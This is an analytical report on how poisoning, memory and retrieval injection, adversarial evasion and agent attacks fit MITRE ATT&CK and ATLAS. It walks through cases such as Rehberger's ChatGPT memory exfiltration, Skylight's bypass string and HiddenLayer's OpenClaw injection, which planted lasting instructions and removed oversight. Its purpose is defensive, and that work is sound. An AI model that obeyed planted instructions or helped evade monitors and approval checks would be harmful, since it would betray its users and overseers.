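The ATT&CK technique Compromise Host Software Binary, which covers altering an installed program, fits an attack in which someone breaks into a server and overwrites the model file. The company can detect the change by comparing the file's hash with the original's, then restore the original.

If the poison came in through the training data, the fingerprints match because the original is itself poisoned. Ordinary software can have the same problem when an attacker gets malicious code into a supplier's product before release, but the supplier can find the code, remove it and issue a new version. The developer of a poisoned model has no such code to remove, for the reasons Lasnier and colleagues found, and must retrain the model or try a treatment that may not work.

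ATT&CK therefore already has a tactic that covers this stage, at least for backdoors that the attacker can reuse. It lacks a technique for planting such a backdoor through training data, and detection and removal differ enough to justify adding one under MITRE's own rules. The ATLAS entries for manipulating a model and for poisoning training data have no link to an ATT&CK technique. This is only weak evidence of a gap, because the general ATLAS entry for User Execution has no link either, even though ATT&CK has a technique of that name.

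### Documents that a model looks up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using text retrieved from a document collection. An attacker who gets a document into the collection can change the retrieved text, and so the answer, without changing the model's weights. The attacker may be able to do this without breaking in, as in NVIDIA's example of an application that collects posts from a public forum.

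A planted document can affect an answer each time someone asks about its subject. Huang and colleagues mention a 2024 attack by Chen and co-authors that required no training. It planted malicious examples in an agent's memory or retrieval database, and the agent retrieved them in response to particular inputs. A planted document is less reliable for the attacker than a backdoor in the weights, because a better match for the question may push it out of the search results.

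Restarting the application or changing its passwords does not remove the document, and neither does reinstalling the software if the collection is stored separately. Deleting the document removes its influence if the company also deletes any copies in the search index and stops collecting from the source, since the application may otherwise collect the same post again the next night.

Security teams already know a similar attack. Attackers have long left malicious scripts in website comment sections, and the site then delivers them to every later visitor. Persistence is a reasonable label if the model keeps receiving instructions from the document. The Persistence column doesn't list a technique for this, but a curator could add it as a type of altered stored content. Detection is the main weakness in defence, since the document is ordinary text and may look like all the others.

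### Text that an agent remembers

Agent memory differs from a document collection in that the agent writes it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, has a compact description of how this works. Let M_t be the contents of memory after session t. During the session the agent does its work and leaves a record τ_t of what it read and did. At the end it updates its memory, and before the next session it looks up whatever seems relevant to the new task:

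M_t = U( M_{t−1}, τ_t )

c_{t+1} = ρ( M_t, x_{t+1} )

U is the updating step, ρ is the lookup, x_{t+1} is the new task, and c_{t+1} is the remembered text that the agent reads before starting the task. An attacker who once inserts text into something the agent reads during session t can affect M_t and, through it, every later session. The attacker doesn't have to change the model, the user's requests or the memory software.

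*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that malicious outside content can plant false memories about a user in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that the assistants can retrieve and use those memories after the content is gone. Similarly, once the invoice agent from the first section has stored a false bank account for a supplier, deleting the email that supplied it will not stop next month's payment from going to that account.

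In an early case, from 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could plant memories in ChatGPT. He then showed that a planted instruction could make the Mac app send the user's conversations to an attacker's server across sessions. OpenAI blocked the route by which the conversations left, which addressed the Exfiltration stage of the attack. But Rehberger reported that untrusted content could still write to memory, so the fix left the Persistence stage largely unaddressed.

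MITRE added this kind of attack to ATLAS in 2025, among 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents that it developed with the security company Zenity. Zenity describes AI Agent Context Poisoning as having two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread. Memory covers changes that carry over to future chat sessions. Thread covers instructions that last only for the rest of one conversation, although that conversation may continue over several sessions. Thread poisoning is a much weaker form of persistence because a user can escape it by starting a new conversation.

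Companies have since used planted memories for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses, including health and finance firms and one company that sold security products.

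These are counts of attempts, some of which may have failed. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. A biased recommendation is also less serious than Rehberger's result. Still, the cases show that people outside research are using the method, and ready-made tools for it are freely available.

Microsoft's classification bears on the dispute over stages because it required techniques that ATT&CK lacked in February 2026, but only tactics that ATT&CK already had. Microsoft filed the click under ATT&CK's Malicious Link technique, within Execution. For the injected instruction and the planted memory, it used ATLAS techniques within Execution and Persistence. ATT&CK version 20 has since added prompt injection, but not memory poisoning. Persistence also seems right by the test suggested earlier. The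 companies do not come back to use the memories they planted, but the memories keep working in their favor, and Microsoft compares the practice to adware.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences designed for prompt injection only partly cover memory, and that agents which store and look up more are better at long tasks but easier to poison. One defence is to check each item before the agent stores it. In the tests for *MemPoison* (2026), such checks became much less effective when attacks went beyond plainly false entries, for example by spreading the harm over several entries or having it lie dormant until a certain context appeared. These attacks can get past the checks because each entry may look harmless when the agent writes it.

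Some published attacks may be less practical than they look. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that discards duplicates would have stopped it. Detection also looks promising. In *Hidden in Memory*, simple detectors that read a model's internal values could distinguish injected examples from normal ones, with scores of 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

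Deleting a false memory is easy once someone has found it, and most assistants let users view and delete what they have stored. But later memories may depend on it. Once c_{t+1} contains the false entry, the record τ_{t+1} may reflect it, and the agent uses that record to update its memory again. The invoice agent might note that it paid the supplier successfully, which makes the false account look confirmed. To be sure of removing the false entry and everything derived from it, the owner would have to restore M_{t−1} and lose what the agent has legitimately learned since.

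### Agent configuration

An agent's configuration file contains settings such as its standing instructions and the tools it may use. ATLAS lists changing this file as a technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration, which also came from the work with Zenity. The change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the file.

Persistence in an agent's memory is the weakest case for a gap in ATT&CK. The attacker alters a file so that a program behaves differently the next time it runs, which defenders have dealt with for decades. They can restrict who may edit the file, record every change and restore an earlier version. The unfamiliar part is that a harmful change may be a sentence in plain English, so a reviewer has to understand what the agent will do with it.

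In July 2026 MITRE added a technique that falls between configuration and weights. Besides weights, some model files contain templates that determine how a program assembles the text it sends to the model. An attacker who changes a template can insert hidden instructions into every request without altering the weights. Examining only the weights would miss the change, but comparing the file with a trustworthy original would reveal it, and replacing the file would remove it.

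### What ordinary clean-up leaves in place

After an ordinary intrusion, a company might restart its machines, change passwords and reinstall software, but none of these measures reliably removes the changes described here. The table assumes that the attacker no longer has access and that the company reinstalls the same model.

| Measure | Poisoned weights | Planted document | Planted memory | Altered configuration |
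|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Remain | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| New passwords | Remain | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Reinstalled software | Remain, unless the attacker altered only the local copy | Remains if stored separately | Remains if stored with the user's account | Remains if the installer keeps old settings |
| Deleting the attacker's original text or data | Remain | Remains until the company also deletes its own copies | Remains | Remains |
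| Deleting or correcting the changed item | No single item to delete | Removed | Removed, except for later memories based on it | Removed |
| Restoring a copy from before the attack | Removed, with any later training | Removed | Removed, with any later memories | Removed |

Resetting passwords is still worthwhile because it may stop the attacker from making the change again. It does nothing about the forum post, the email or the web button, because the attacker needed no password for those.

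Text planted by an attacker can also affect a model's weights, because developers often train a new model on records of an older one at work. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boisvert and co-authors in which an attacker poisoned what the older model observed, and the new model learned a backdoor that leaked data. If a company finds a planted instruction only after training a model on its agents' records, it may have to remove a backdoor from the new model as well as delete the text.

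## Evasion when the target is a model

A backdoor lets an attacker choose in advance which inputs a model will get wrong. An attacker who can't change the model can still look for inputs it already gets wrong. Researchers call this evasion, but security teams also use the word for an intruder's efforts to go unnoticed. Both meanings apply when a virus scanner labels a malicious program harmless. Only the researchers' meaning applies when a car's vision system reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, because that system isn't designed to detect intruders.

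The 2020 matrix put every attack that makes a working model make errors into one evasion column. ATT&CK never had a column for these attacks. It had one for hiding from defenders, which MITRE divided in April 2026. Whether causing a model's errors belongs to the same stage as hiding from defenders depends mostly on what the model is for.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to an input x, and let y be the right label, which the model gets correct. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ for which

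f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An adversarial example is an input x′ that the model gets wrong and that differs from x by at most ε, where ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer t, so the first condition becomes f(x′) = t.

The correct label for x′ must still be y. If someone repaints a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a model that classifies it as a speed limit sign has made no error. The limit ε is meant to rule out such cases, because a small enough change leaves the sign looking like a stop sign to a person. For images, researchers often measure the largest change to any single pixel and set ε low enough that people see no difference.

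Limiting the size of the change works less well for programs. Changing a single byte may break a program, while adding a large block of unused data may not affect what it does. For malware, it makes more sense to use the set S(x) from the discussion of robustness, which contains every altered version the attacker can produce, and to require that each version still does its damage. The definition for pictures is then a special case in which S(x) contains every x′ within ε of x.

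### Why learned boundaries allow it

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. An input has an adversarial example within distance ε exactly when a region with a wrong label comes within ε of it. In many learned models, decision boundaries run surprisingly close to ordinary inputs.

One reason is that training counts only the errors on the example messages, so it has little control over where the boundary runs in places that contain no examples. Most possible inputs lie in such places. A small colour picture may consist of 50,000 numbers, and no training set could cover more than a tiny part of the possible combinations. Honest users mostly send inputs that resemble the examples, but an attacker can send ones that don't.

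The length of an input matters too. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each part of the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses a label according to whether the score is above or below zero. If the input has d parts and none of them changes by more than ε, the score can change by at most

ε × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| )

where w₁ to w_d are the weights. With 50,000 parts, an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 1 in each part, the score could move by as much as 50. A picture with a score of 20 could therefore end up on the wrong side of the boundary, even though a typical part contributed only 0.001 to the change. Large neural networks are more complicated than this, but over short distances many of them behave roughly like such a sum. A person looking at the picture has no reason to notice thousands of tiny differences that all favour the same answer.

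Models also learn from any feature that distinguishes the classes in their training data, even if it has little to do with the right answer. If harmless programs tend to contain certain kinds of text, a malware classifier may treat that text as a sign that a file is harmless. An attacker can then add the text to a malicious file to improve its score, while the file remains just as harmful.

Handwritten rules have a similar weakness, since a spammer can avoid a banned phrase, but they are easier to repair. Retraining a learned filter with the deceptive inputs included moves its decision boundary in ways that are hard to predict and may open a gap elsewhere.

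### When the model is the guard

Cylance sold antivirus products that used a learned model to detect malware. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight created what MITRE calls in ATLAS a "universal bypass string". When they added the string to the end of a malicious file, the detector no longer caught the file.

An ordinary adversarial example is a change made for one input. A universal one is a single addition a that works for many. If x + a is the file x with the addition at the end, then

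f(x + a) = harmless, for many different malicious files x

Once someone has studied a detection model and found a way to evade it, anyone can use that method without knowing how the model works. This makes the attack much more useful to criminals.

A criminal who used the string would be deceiving the model to hide malware from antivirus software, as other malware authors try to do. In 2019, ATT&CK already had a technique called Binary Padding for adding junk data to a malicious file. Padding changes the file's fingerprint, so a scanner that compares files with a list of known malware will miss it.

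The two methods look almost identical but work for different reasons. Any change to a file alters its fingerprint, whereas Skylight's string had to be something that the model treated as a sign of a harmless file. A company can counter padding by checking parts of a file separately, but to fix a learned detector it must retrain the model or add another check beside it. These differences might justify a separate technique under the ATT&CK curators' rules, but hardly a separate tactic.

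Security companies have found the same weakness in their own products. MITRE records that Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's malware detection models without access to its internals. They needed to know only its features (the measurements the model takes from each file) to get most of their altered malware past it. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks got the traffic between malware and its controller past a deep learning detector. They also found a general way to alter domain names so that most machine-learning detectors missed the throwaway addresses used by networks of infected computers.

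Like the copying of the Proofpoint filter, these were all tests by researchers, not attacks by criminals. Evading a model also does not necessarily defeat the whole defence. Malware that gets past a scanner still has to run, contact its controller and collect files, and each step gives defenders another chance to detect it.

### When the model is the product

In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley attacked the translation services of Google and Systran. They queried the services to build a proxy model nearly as good as the commercial ones, then used it to find adversarial examples that also worked on the public websites. According to MITRE, the altered inputs made the services change chosen words, produce vulgar text or leave out whole sentences.

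The translation service in this case was not a security control, and the researchers had nothing to hide from it. If a criminal did the same to a contract or a safety notice, the wrong translation would itself be the harm, so the attack would belong under Impact. The demonstration is less alarming than it may sound because the researchers supplied the inputs themselves. To harm someone else, an attacker would have to get that person to translate the altered text, perhaps by publishing it.

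The altered stop sign is similar, except that the attacker may well want to hide the alteration from people. If it is obvious, someone will probably report the sign and the city will replace it. The attack therefore involves both meanings of evasion, since a small ε helps the attacker avoid attention from passers-by and the purpose is to cause an error in the car.

Companies have fewer chances to stop this kind of attack. If a malware scanner fails, defenders can still stop the later stages of the intrusion, but a car that has misread a stop sign may be in the junction a second later. Any further protection has to be built into the product, for example a map that also records where the stop signs are. ATT&CK Enterprise does not cover car cameras, so the lack of an entry for altered road signs is weak evidence about the quality of its columns.

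### One technique under three tactics

Evade AI Model is the ATLAS technique for making a model err. It covers adversarial data that a model misidentifies and deepfakes used to fool a model that should receive authentic data. In the July 2026 data file, MITRE links the technique to three tactics, which correspond to three jobs a model may have.

| Tactic in ATLAS | The model's job | What the attacker gains from the error |
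|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Deciding who may enter, as in a face check at login | Entry to the system |
| Defense Evasion | Looking for attackers, as in a malware scanner | A better chance of going unnoticed |
| Impact | Doing the work itself, as in translation or driving | A wrong result that harms someone |

A single face recognition model could appear in all three rows. If it unlocks an account, someone who fools it gets in. If it compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people, someone who fools it stays hidden. If it sorts a newspaper's photographs, someone who fools it may put the wrong name under a picture. NIST's taxonomy calls all three evasion because it sorts attacks by method, and the input and the error could be much the same each time. That suits a tester measuring how easily the model makes mistakes, but a security team also needs to know what the mistake lets the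 attacker do.

The red-team exercise against Microsoft's internal Azure service is an example of the third row. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists Evade AI Model as the eighth and last step, under Impact. The team aimed to disrupt the service, and the model's errors did that directly.

Giving one technique several tactics is normal in ATT&CK too. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019) describes malware that checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment, and places the technique under both Stealth and Discovery. The malware learns about its surroundings and uses that knowledge to avoid being studied. Three tactics is still a lot, and only one other technique in the July ATLAS file has as many.

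Evade AI Model is more open to criticism for its breadth than for appearing in several columns. It covers deepfakes, which are not strictly adversarial examples because they need not be slightly altered versions of anything. MITRE lists deepfake detection as a defence against the technique, which would help against a forged face but not against Skylight's string. Because the two need different defences, two sub-techniques would seem reasonable, but ATLAS has none for this technique.

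It can also be hard to tell whether a model made an error. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California after passing identity checks run by the company ID.me. He obtained forged driving licences with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie for each check. The face comparison may have been right every time, because both pictures showed the same man. MITRE says the forged licences were accepted because of flaws in the company's verification process, and better face recognition alone might not have stopped him.

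Defenders have little official guidance on what traces to look for. MITRE's D3FEND, another catalogue, connects attack techniques to the files, processes and network traffic they affect. Its page for this technique, which MITRE calls *Evade AI Model*, has no such connections yet, and MITRE asks readers to contribute some. The entry may simply be unfinished, but it is also difficult to fill in because the deceptive input may be an ordinary file or photograph that the model processes as usual.

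### Why ATT&CK split Defense Evasion

Until April 2026, ATT&CK's Defense Evasion column covered everything intruders did to avoid detection, whether they switched off the antivirus software or slipped a file past it. Y-Security's *TA0005 Defense Evasion*, a copy of the old entry, lists 47 techniques. Its description includes both uninstalling or disabling security software and disguising data and scripts.

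Version 19 split the column on 28 April into Stealth, which kept the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment, which became TA0112. MITRE defines Stealth as techniques that make malicious activity look normal or reduce its traces while "leaving defensive systems intact". Defense Impairment requires "direct interference with defensive systems", so that defenders can no longer see what is happening or trust what they see.

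Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) says the split of Defense Evasion follows the attacker's intent, and that some techniques appear under both new headings because real actions don't always fit under only one. SCYTHE, which sells attack simulation software, warns that companies need to update any detection rules and exercises that refer to Defense Evasion. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* notes that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28", so the new columns are a better way of sorting existing behaviour, not a response to new attacks.

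The division is useful because the two kinds of behaviour leave different signs. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) records that the group Agrius used a publicly available driver to stop and remove security software. A company can check whether its security software is still running. The detection strategy in MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) looks for suspicious activity around security products followed by crashes. With Stealth, nothing has stopped or crashed, so defenders have to recognise the malicious activity itself.

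Some of the distinctions between Stealth and Defense Impairment are fine. Clearing a compromised account's command history comes under Stealth, but preventing the computer from recording that history comes under Defense Impairment, as does clearing the Windows event logs. Stealth seems to cover removing particular traces, and Defense Impairment damaging the monitoring itself, though clearing a whole event log could be described either way.

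Hiding from defenses and disabling them both help an attacker avoid getting caught, but MITRE still split them into separate columns. People who want separate columns for attacks on models can cite this split as evidence that a difference in the attacker's immediate goal may be enough to justify one. The precedent is limited, though, because MITRE was dividing a crowded column of existing techniques, and ATT&CK has no comparably large set of techniques for attacks on models.

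### A detector that keeps running and is wrong

When an attacker evades a detector like Cylance's, the detector still scans the file, reports it as harmless and goes on to the next one. This matches Positive Technologies' summary of Stealth, in which security tools keep running but fail to detect the threat.

This kind of evasion could also fit under Defense Impairment. MITRE includes techniques there that "undermine the effectiveness and trustworthiness of security controls", and a string that gets many kinds of malware past a product undermines that product. The column also contains a technique for exploiting vulnerabilities in security software, and one could call a model's blind spot a vulnerability. But Stealth has a parallel technique for exploiting vulnerabilities to avoid detection, so calling the blind spot a vulnerability doesn't settle which column it belongs in.

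Stealth seems the better choice because the attacker has not changed the detector's parameters, so the detector will treat the next file as it would have otherwise. Stealth only requires hiding from the observer that matters, so Skylight's altered files qualify even though an analyst or a different product could still have recognised them as malware. ATT&CK likewise puts hidden files under Stealth, although they are easy to find with the right tool.

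In the notation f(x; θ), an attacker who changes only the detector's input x is using Stealth. An attacker who changes its parameters θ, for instance by poisoning a malware classifier so that it misses one family of malware, has damaged a security control, so Defense Impairment fits better. A dormant backdoor in a detector would count as Defense Impairment when the attacker plants it and as Stealth when a malicious file later triggers it.

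The rule has exceptions because ATT&CK sorts actions by purpose, not mechanism. An attacker might send a company thousands of harmless files that its detector wrongly flags, hoping that staff will start to ignore the alerts or make the detector less sensitive. This attacker changes only the inputs, not θ, but the attack is still Defense Impairment because its purpose is to stop defenders from trusting their tools.

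ATLAS had not adopted the new division by July 2026. In that month's file, MITRE still calls the tactic Defense Evasion but links it to TA0005, which is now Stealth. MITRE had last edited the tactic's entry in April 2025, a year before the split, so the old name looks like a leftover rather than a decision to keep hiding from defenses and disabling them under one tactic. For Evade AI Model, the link happens to point to the correct tactic whenever the target model serves as a defense.

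Stealth fits some of the other 14 techniques in that ATLAS column less well. One is Modify AI Agent Configuration, which can include removing the requirement that a person approve an agent's actions. This breaks a safeguard, so Defense Impairment would be more accurate. Jailbreaking is harder to classify. It gets past a model's refusals without changing the model, which resembles Stealth under the rule above, but a user who openly argues a chatbot out of a refusal isn't hiding. If MITRE renamed the ATLAS column Stealth, the heading would misdescribe both techniques.

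## What recorded incidents show about these stages

Researchers carried out most of the attacks on models described so far. They produced Skylight's string, the copy of the Proofpoint filter and the garbled translations to expose weaknesses. ATT&CK's curators give most weight to what attackers have actually done, so the case for new columns is weaker if criminals seldom attack models in these ways. Public evidence for the two distinctive ATLAS stages is uneven. Criminals go to some trouble to get access to models, but there is very little evidence that they build copies to practise on.

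### Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized

In 2025 MITRE began grading ATLAS techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. Feasible means the technique has worked in research, Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a similar test on a realistic AI system, and Realized means real attackers have used it in at least one incident. Users can filter the matrix by grade, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps them prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

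These are the grades in release 2026.07 for the four forms of model access, the main ways of preparing an attack on a model, and the main poisoning, evasion and injection techniques:

| Group | Technique | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI Model Access | Using a query interface | Realized |
| AI Model Access | Using a product that contains the model | Realized |
| AI Model Access | Changing the physical scene | Demonstrated |
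| AI Model Access | Full possession of the model | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Creating a proxy model | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Verifying the attack | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Crafting adversarial data | Realized |
| Poisoning | Corrupting training data | Realized |
| Poisoning | Poisoning a model's weights | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning | Planting documents for retrieval | Demonstrated |
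| Poisoning | Poisoning an agent's memory | Demonstrated |
| Evasion | Making a model err | Realized |
| Prompt injection | Direct | Realized |
| Prompt injection | Indirect | Demonstrated |

Crafting adversarial data is the only staging technique rated Realized, and only one of its five sub-techniques, changing the input by hand, has that rating. The other four are Demonstrated, including the two kinds of automatic search and the transfer of an attack from a proxy to its target. Using a ready-made model as a proxy is only Feasible. So MITRE has recorded no case of a real attacker using a proxy model to prepare an attack, the activity that best distinguishes AI Attack Staging from ordinary preparation.

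Several attacks can be carried out either with ordinary malicious code or through the model, and real attackers seem to prefer the code. For model files, MITRE gives embedded malware a higher grade than poisoned weights. The tools that agents use, such as a program for sending email, show the same pattern. MITRE grades putting malicious code in a tool as Realized, putting instructions to the model in the tool's description as Demonstrated, and having the tool return instructions along with its results as Feasible. In one real case, an attacker used a poisoned tool to steal users' emails without needing to mislead any model.

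Membership inference, which could reveal whose records a hospital used to train its model, is also rated only Feasible, although NIST treats it as a major class of attack.

The grades are a rough guide. One incident is enough for Realized, so the grade doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique. Some of the lower grades also look out of date. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes as Feasible, yet its entry cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Memory poisoning is still graded Demonstrated, although Microsoft reported in February that 31 businesses were attempting it. A grade below Realized means that MITRE has not recorded a real attack under that heading, but attacks may still have occurred.

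### Twelve incidents and 29 exercises

MITRE labels each case study in ATLAS as an incident or an exercise. The 41 case studies numbered CS0005 to CS0045 in release 2026.07 cover events from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 12 are incidents and 29 are exercises.

Not all of the 12 incidents were attacks by criminals. In one, an outside researcher found that anybody could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The repository held keys to storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE points out that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misclassify faces, but nobody is known to have done so.

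Sorting the incidents by what happened leaves fewer than half that involve an attempt to make a learned component misbehave:

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| An ordinary security failure affected AI software or infrastructure | Clearview AI's exposed code; a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library; hijacked computing clusters; malware in model files on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site |
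| Attackers used an AI service for their own purposes | Resold access to cloud models; the SesameOp malware; the LAMEHUG malware, which asked a language model for commands |
| Someone tried to make a learned component misbehave, or sold the means to do so | Abuse of Microsoft's Tay chatbot; false identities at ID.me; altered logos on phishing pages; ProKYC, a deepfake tool; the Skynet malware prototype |

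The clearest case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users organised a campaign of abusive messages, Tay began sending similar messages to other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The attackers needed neither a proxy model nor knowledge of how Tay worked, because they could see from its replies that the attack was working.

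Three of the other four cases are weaker evidence. The man who deceived ID.me may not have caused any error in the face comparison, as discussed above. ProKYC is a tool that criminals can buy to create false identity documents and selfie videos, and MITRE describes how a buyer could use it rather than a particular fraud. The Skynet malware contained text apparently meant to make AI tools that analyze malware report it as harmless, but the text did not work on the models that researchers at the security company Check Point tested, and the malware was unfinished. Tay and the altered logos are the cases in which an attacker most clearly got a model to go wrong.

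Evidence for AI Model Access is stronger. The security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen credentials to reach language models in the cloud. The criminals checked which models each account could use and set up a service to resell the access. Sysdig estimated the victim's worst-case bill for a single model at $46,000 a day. Storm-2139 ran a similar business, and Claude's answers have been copied on a large scale. Of these cases, only the copying gives much support to a separate access stage, because the resellers got in with stolen credentials.

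### One OpenClaw attack in two matrices

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks across a user's systems without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on it from late January and early February. Researchers carried out all four, although Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "incidents" and refers to techniques that "adversaries rely on".

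A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet and could read credentials for the services connected to them. Others published a poisoned add-on whose download count passed 4,000 within an hour. In a third attack, one click on a malicious link let an attacker take over the computer running the agent.

The fourth attack, by the security company HiddenLayer, is the most useful for comparing ATLAS with ATT&CK because it depends on the model at several points. The researchers put instructions on a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, its model treated the text as if it were OpenClaw's own control signals and ran a script. The script added further instructions to those OpenClaw would give its model in future, which let the researchers send new commands from a remote server.

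MITRE's report lists the techniques for all four attacks in a single table. The rows below cover only HiddenLayer's attack, classified by the definitions in each matrix.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers write the instructions | Resource Development: LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development: Develop Capabilities |
| OpenClaw opens the web page | Initial Access: Drive-by Compromise | Initial Access: Drive-by Compromise |
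| The model follows the instructions on the page | Execution: LLM Prompt Injection (Indirect) | Execution: Indirect Prompt Injection |
| The agent uses one of its tools to run a script | Execution: AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution: Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| The script plants instructions for later use | Persistence: Modify AI Agent Configuration | Persistence, with no technique for an agent's instructions |
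| The agent receives new commands from the server and carries them out | Command and Control: AI Agent | Command and Control: Application Layer Protocol |

ATT&CK has a tactic for each of the six steps. It has a reasonable technique for each of the first three, although it had none for the third when MITRE published the investigation in February. The planted instructions are the clearest gap. An analyst could record that an intruder changed a file, but ATT&CK has no entry to explain why a few sentences of English in that file gave the intruder lasting control.

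For the fourth and sixth steps, ATT&CK describes the activity on the computer but not the agent's part in it. Command and Scripting Interpreter covers the running of a script. But an agent like OpenClaw may run scripts all day for its user, so a defender needs to know whose instruction led to this one. Application Layer Protocol covers the traffic between the agent and the server, but not that it is the agent that carries out the commands.

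ATLAS names every step, but it gives less guidance on what happens once the script is running. Its entry for command interpreters has no sub-techniques and refers readers to ATT&CK. For three techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw table, the advice on defence is "Still Under Investigation". Two of those, a malicious link and an escape from a restricted environment to the host computer, have counterparts in ATT&CK, where a defender could look for advice in the meantime.

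MITRE says the investigation shows "entirely new exploit execution paths" and that it found seven techniques unique to OpenClaw. The data file suggests that the route through the agent was new but many of the techniques used along it were already known. Six techniques in the file date from 30 January 2026, while the attacks were still coming to light, and four of those six have links to existing ATT&CK techniques.

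The investigation also provides little evidence for the two stages specific to ATLAS, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. MITRE's table uses nine tactics, all with ATT&CK counterparts, and includes neither stage. HiddenLayer's researchers may well have tested their instructions on their own copy of OpenClaw, since the software is open source. If so, a victim could not have seen that preparation, and MITRE's table omits it too.

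MITRE recommends prioritizing the techniques that recur across the four attacks, and treats maturity as a rough sign of how likely an attack is. Recurrence helps identify weak points in OpenClaw, but it is poor evidence of what criminals do, because four groups of researchers looking for impressive results may all choose the same methods.

### SesameOp used an AI service as a mailbox

In 2025 Microsoft's incident responders found malware they named SesameOp on a computer where an intruder had been active for several months. The malware fetched commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that lets programs use the company's models, and returned encrypted results the same way. To anyone monitoring the network, this traffic could look like normal use of an AI service.

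MITRE grades the method as Realized and places it under Command and Control. It lists the Assistants API as the target, which is a little misleading, because the intruder was spying on the organisation whose computer the malware had infected. The intruder didn't need to deceive a model, poison its data or find out how it worked. A shared document or a web forum could have carried the commands instead, and ATT&CK already has a technique, Web Service, for hiding commands in a legitimate online service.

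HiddenLayer's attack also ended with the attacker sending commands remotely, but it worked only if the model treated an outsider's text as an instruction. The two attacks need different defences. A company could look for SesameOp by checking which of its programs have a reason to contact OpenAI. That check would not help with OpenClaw, which is supposed to contact an AI model. Its owner would have to examine what the agent had read and done.

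SesameOp, like the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, is evidence that the actions of attackers who use AI still fit ATT&CK's tactics. Counting it as an attack on a model would overstate the number of recorded attacks of that kind.

A method that MITRE added in June 2026 comes closer to an attack on the model itself. Malware asks a public AI assistant to open a web page that the attacker controls, then reads its instructions from the assistant's reply. Here the model relays the instructions, but it is still working as its makers intended, by reading a page and reporting its contents. MITRE grades this method as Demonstrated.

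### Attackers who edit by hand

The case of the altered logos comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and co-authors. A gradient, written ∇f or ∇g above, is the list of rates an attacker uses to work out how to change each part of an input. Much academic work on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker can calculate one, either on the target or on a proxy. The paper's title fairly summarises the sceptics' position that real attackers do not do this.

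In the logs of a commercial product that detects phishing websites, researchers found pages whose makers had apparently altered a brand's logo by hand. The product combined several image classifiers, each detecting a different sign of phishing, such as a login form or a resemblance to a known brand. The altered logos evaded the classifier that compared brands, but the other classifiers still flagged the pages.

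This supports part of each side's argument. Criminals do try to make models err, so evasion in the researchers' sense also happens outside the laboratory. But the people who made these pages seem to have needed only a reasonable guess that a filter would look for the logo, without a proxy model, a query interface or any mathematics. If most evasion is like this, the only entry in a staging column would usually be "changed the picture". The attack as a whole failed, which is also encouraging for defenders, because a method that fools one model may be of little use against a product that combines several.

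This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. First, simple changes are easier to recognise in a log than changes spread over thousands of pixels, so the researchers were more likely to find hand-edited logos than changes made by an automatic search. Second, the evidence dates from 2022, when building a proxy took some skill in machine learning. Attackers can now ask an AI model for help with technical work. Most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used AI to develop capabilities, but that category includes ordinary malware, and the finding does not show that anybody built a proxy.

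### A top-ranked threat with few incidents

Practitioners worry about prompt injection much more than the incident counts would suggest. On 4 August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published a new list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first, as they had in the two previous lists. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

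OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, and many other risks work the same way. For example, a town with good flood defences may have few floods and still have good reason to worry about its river.

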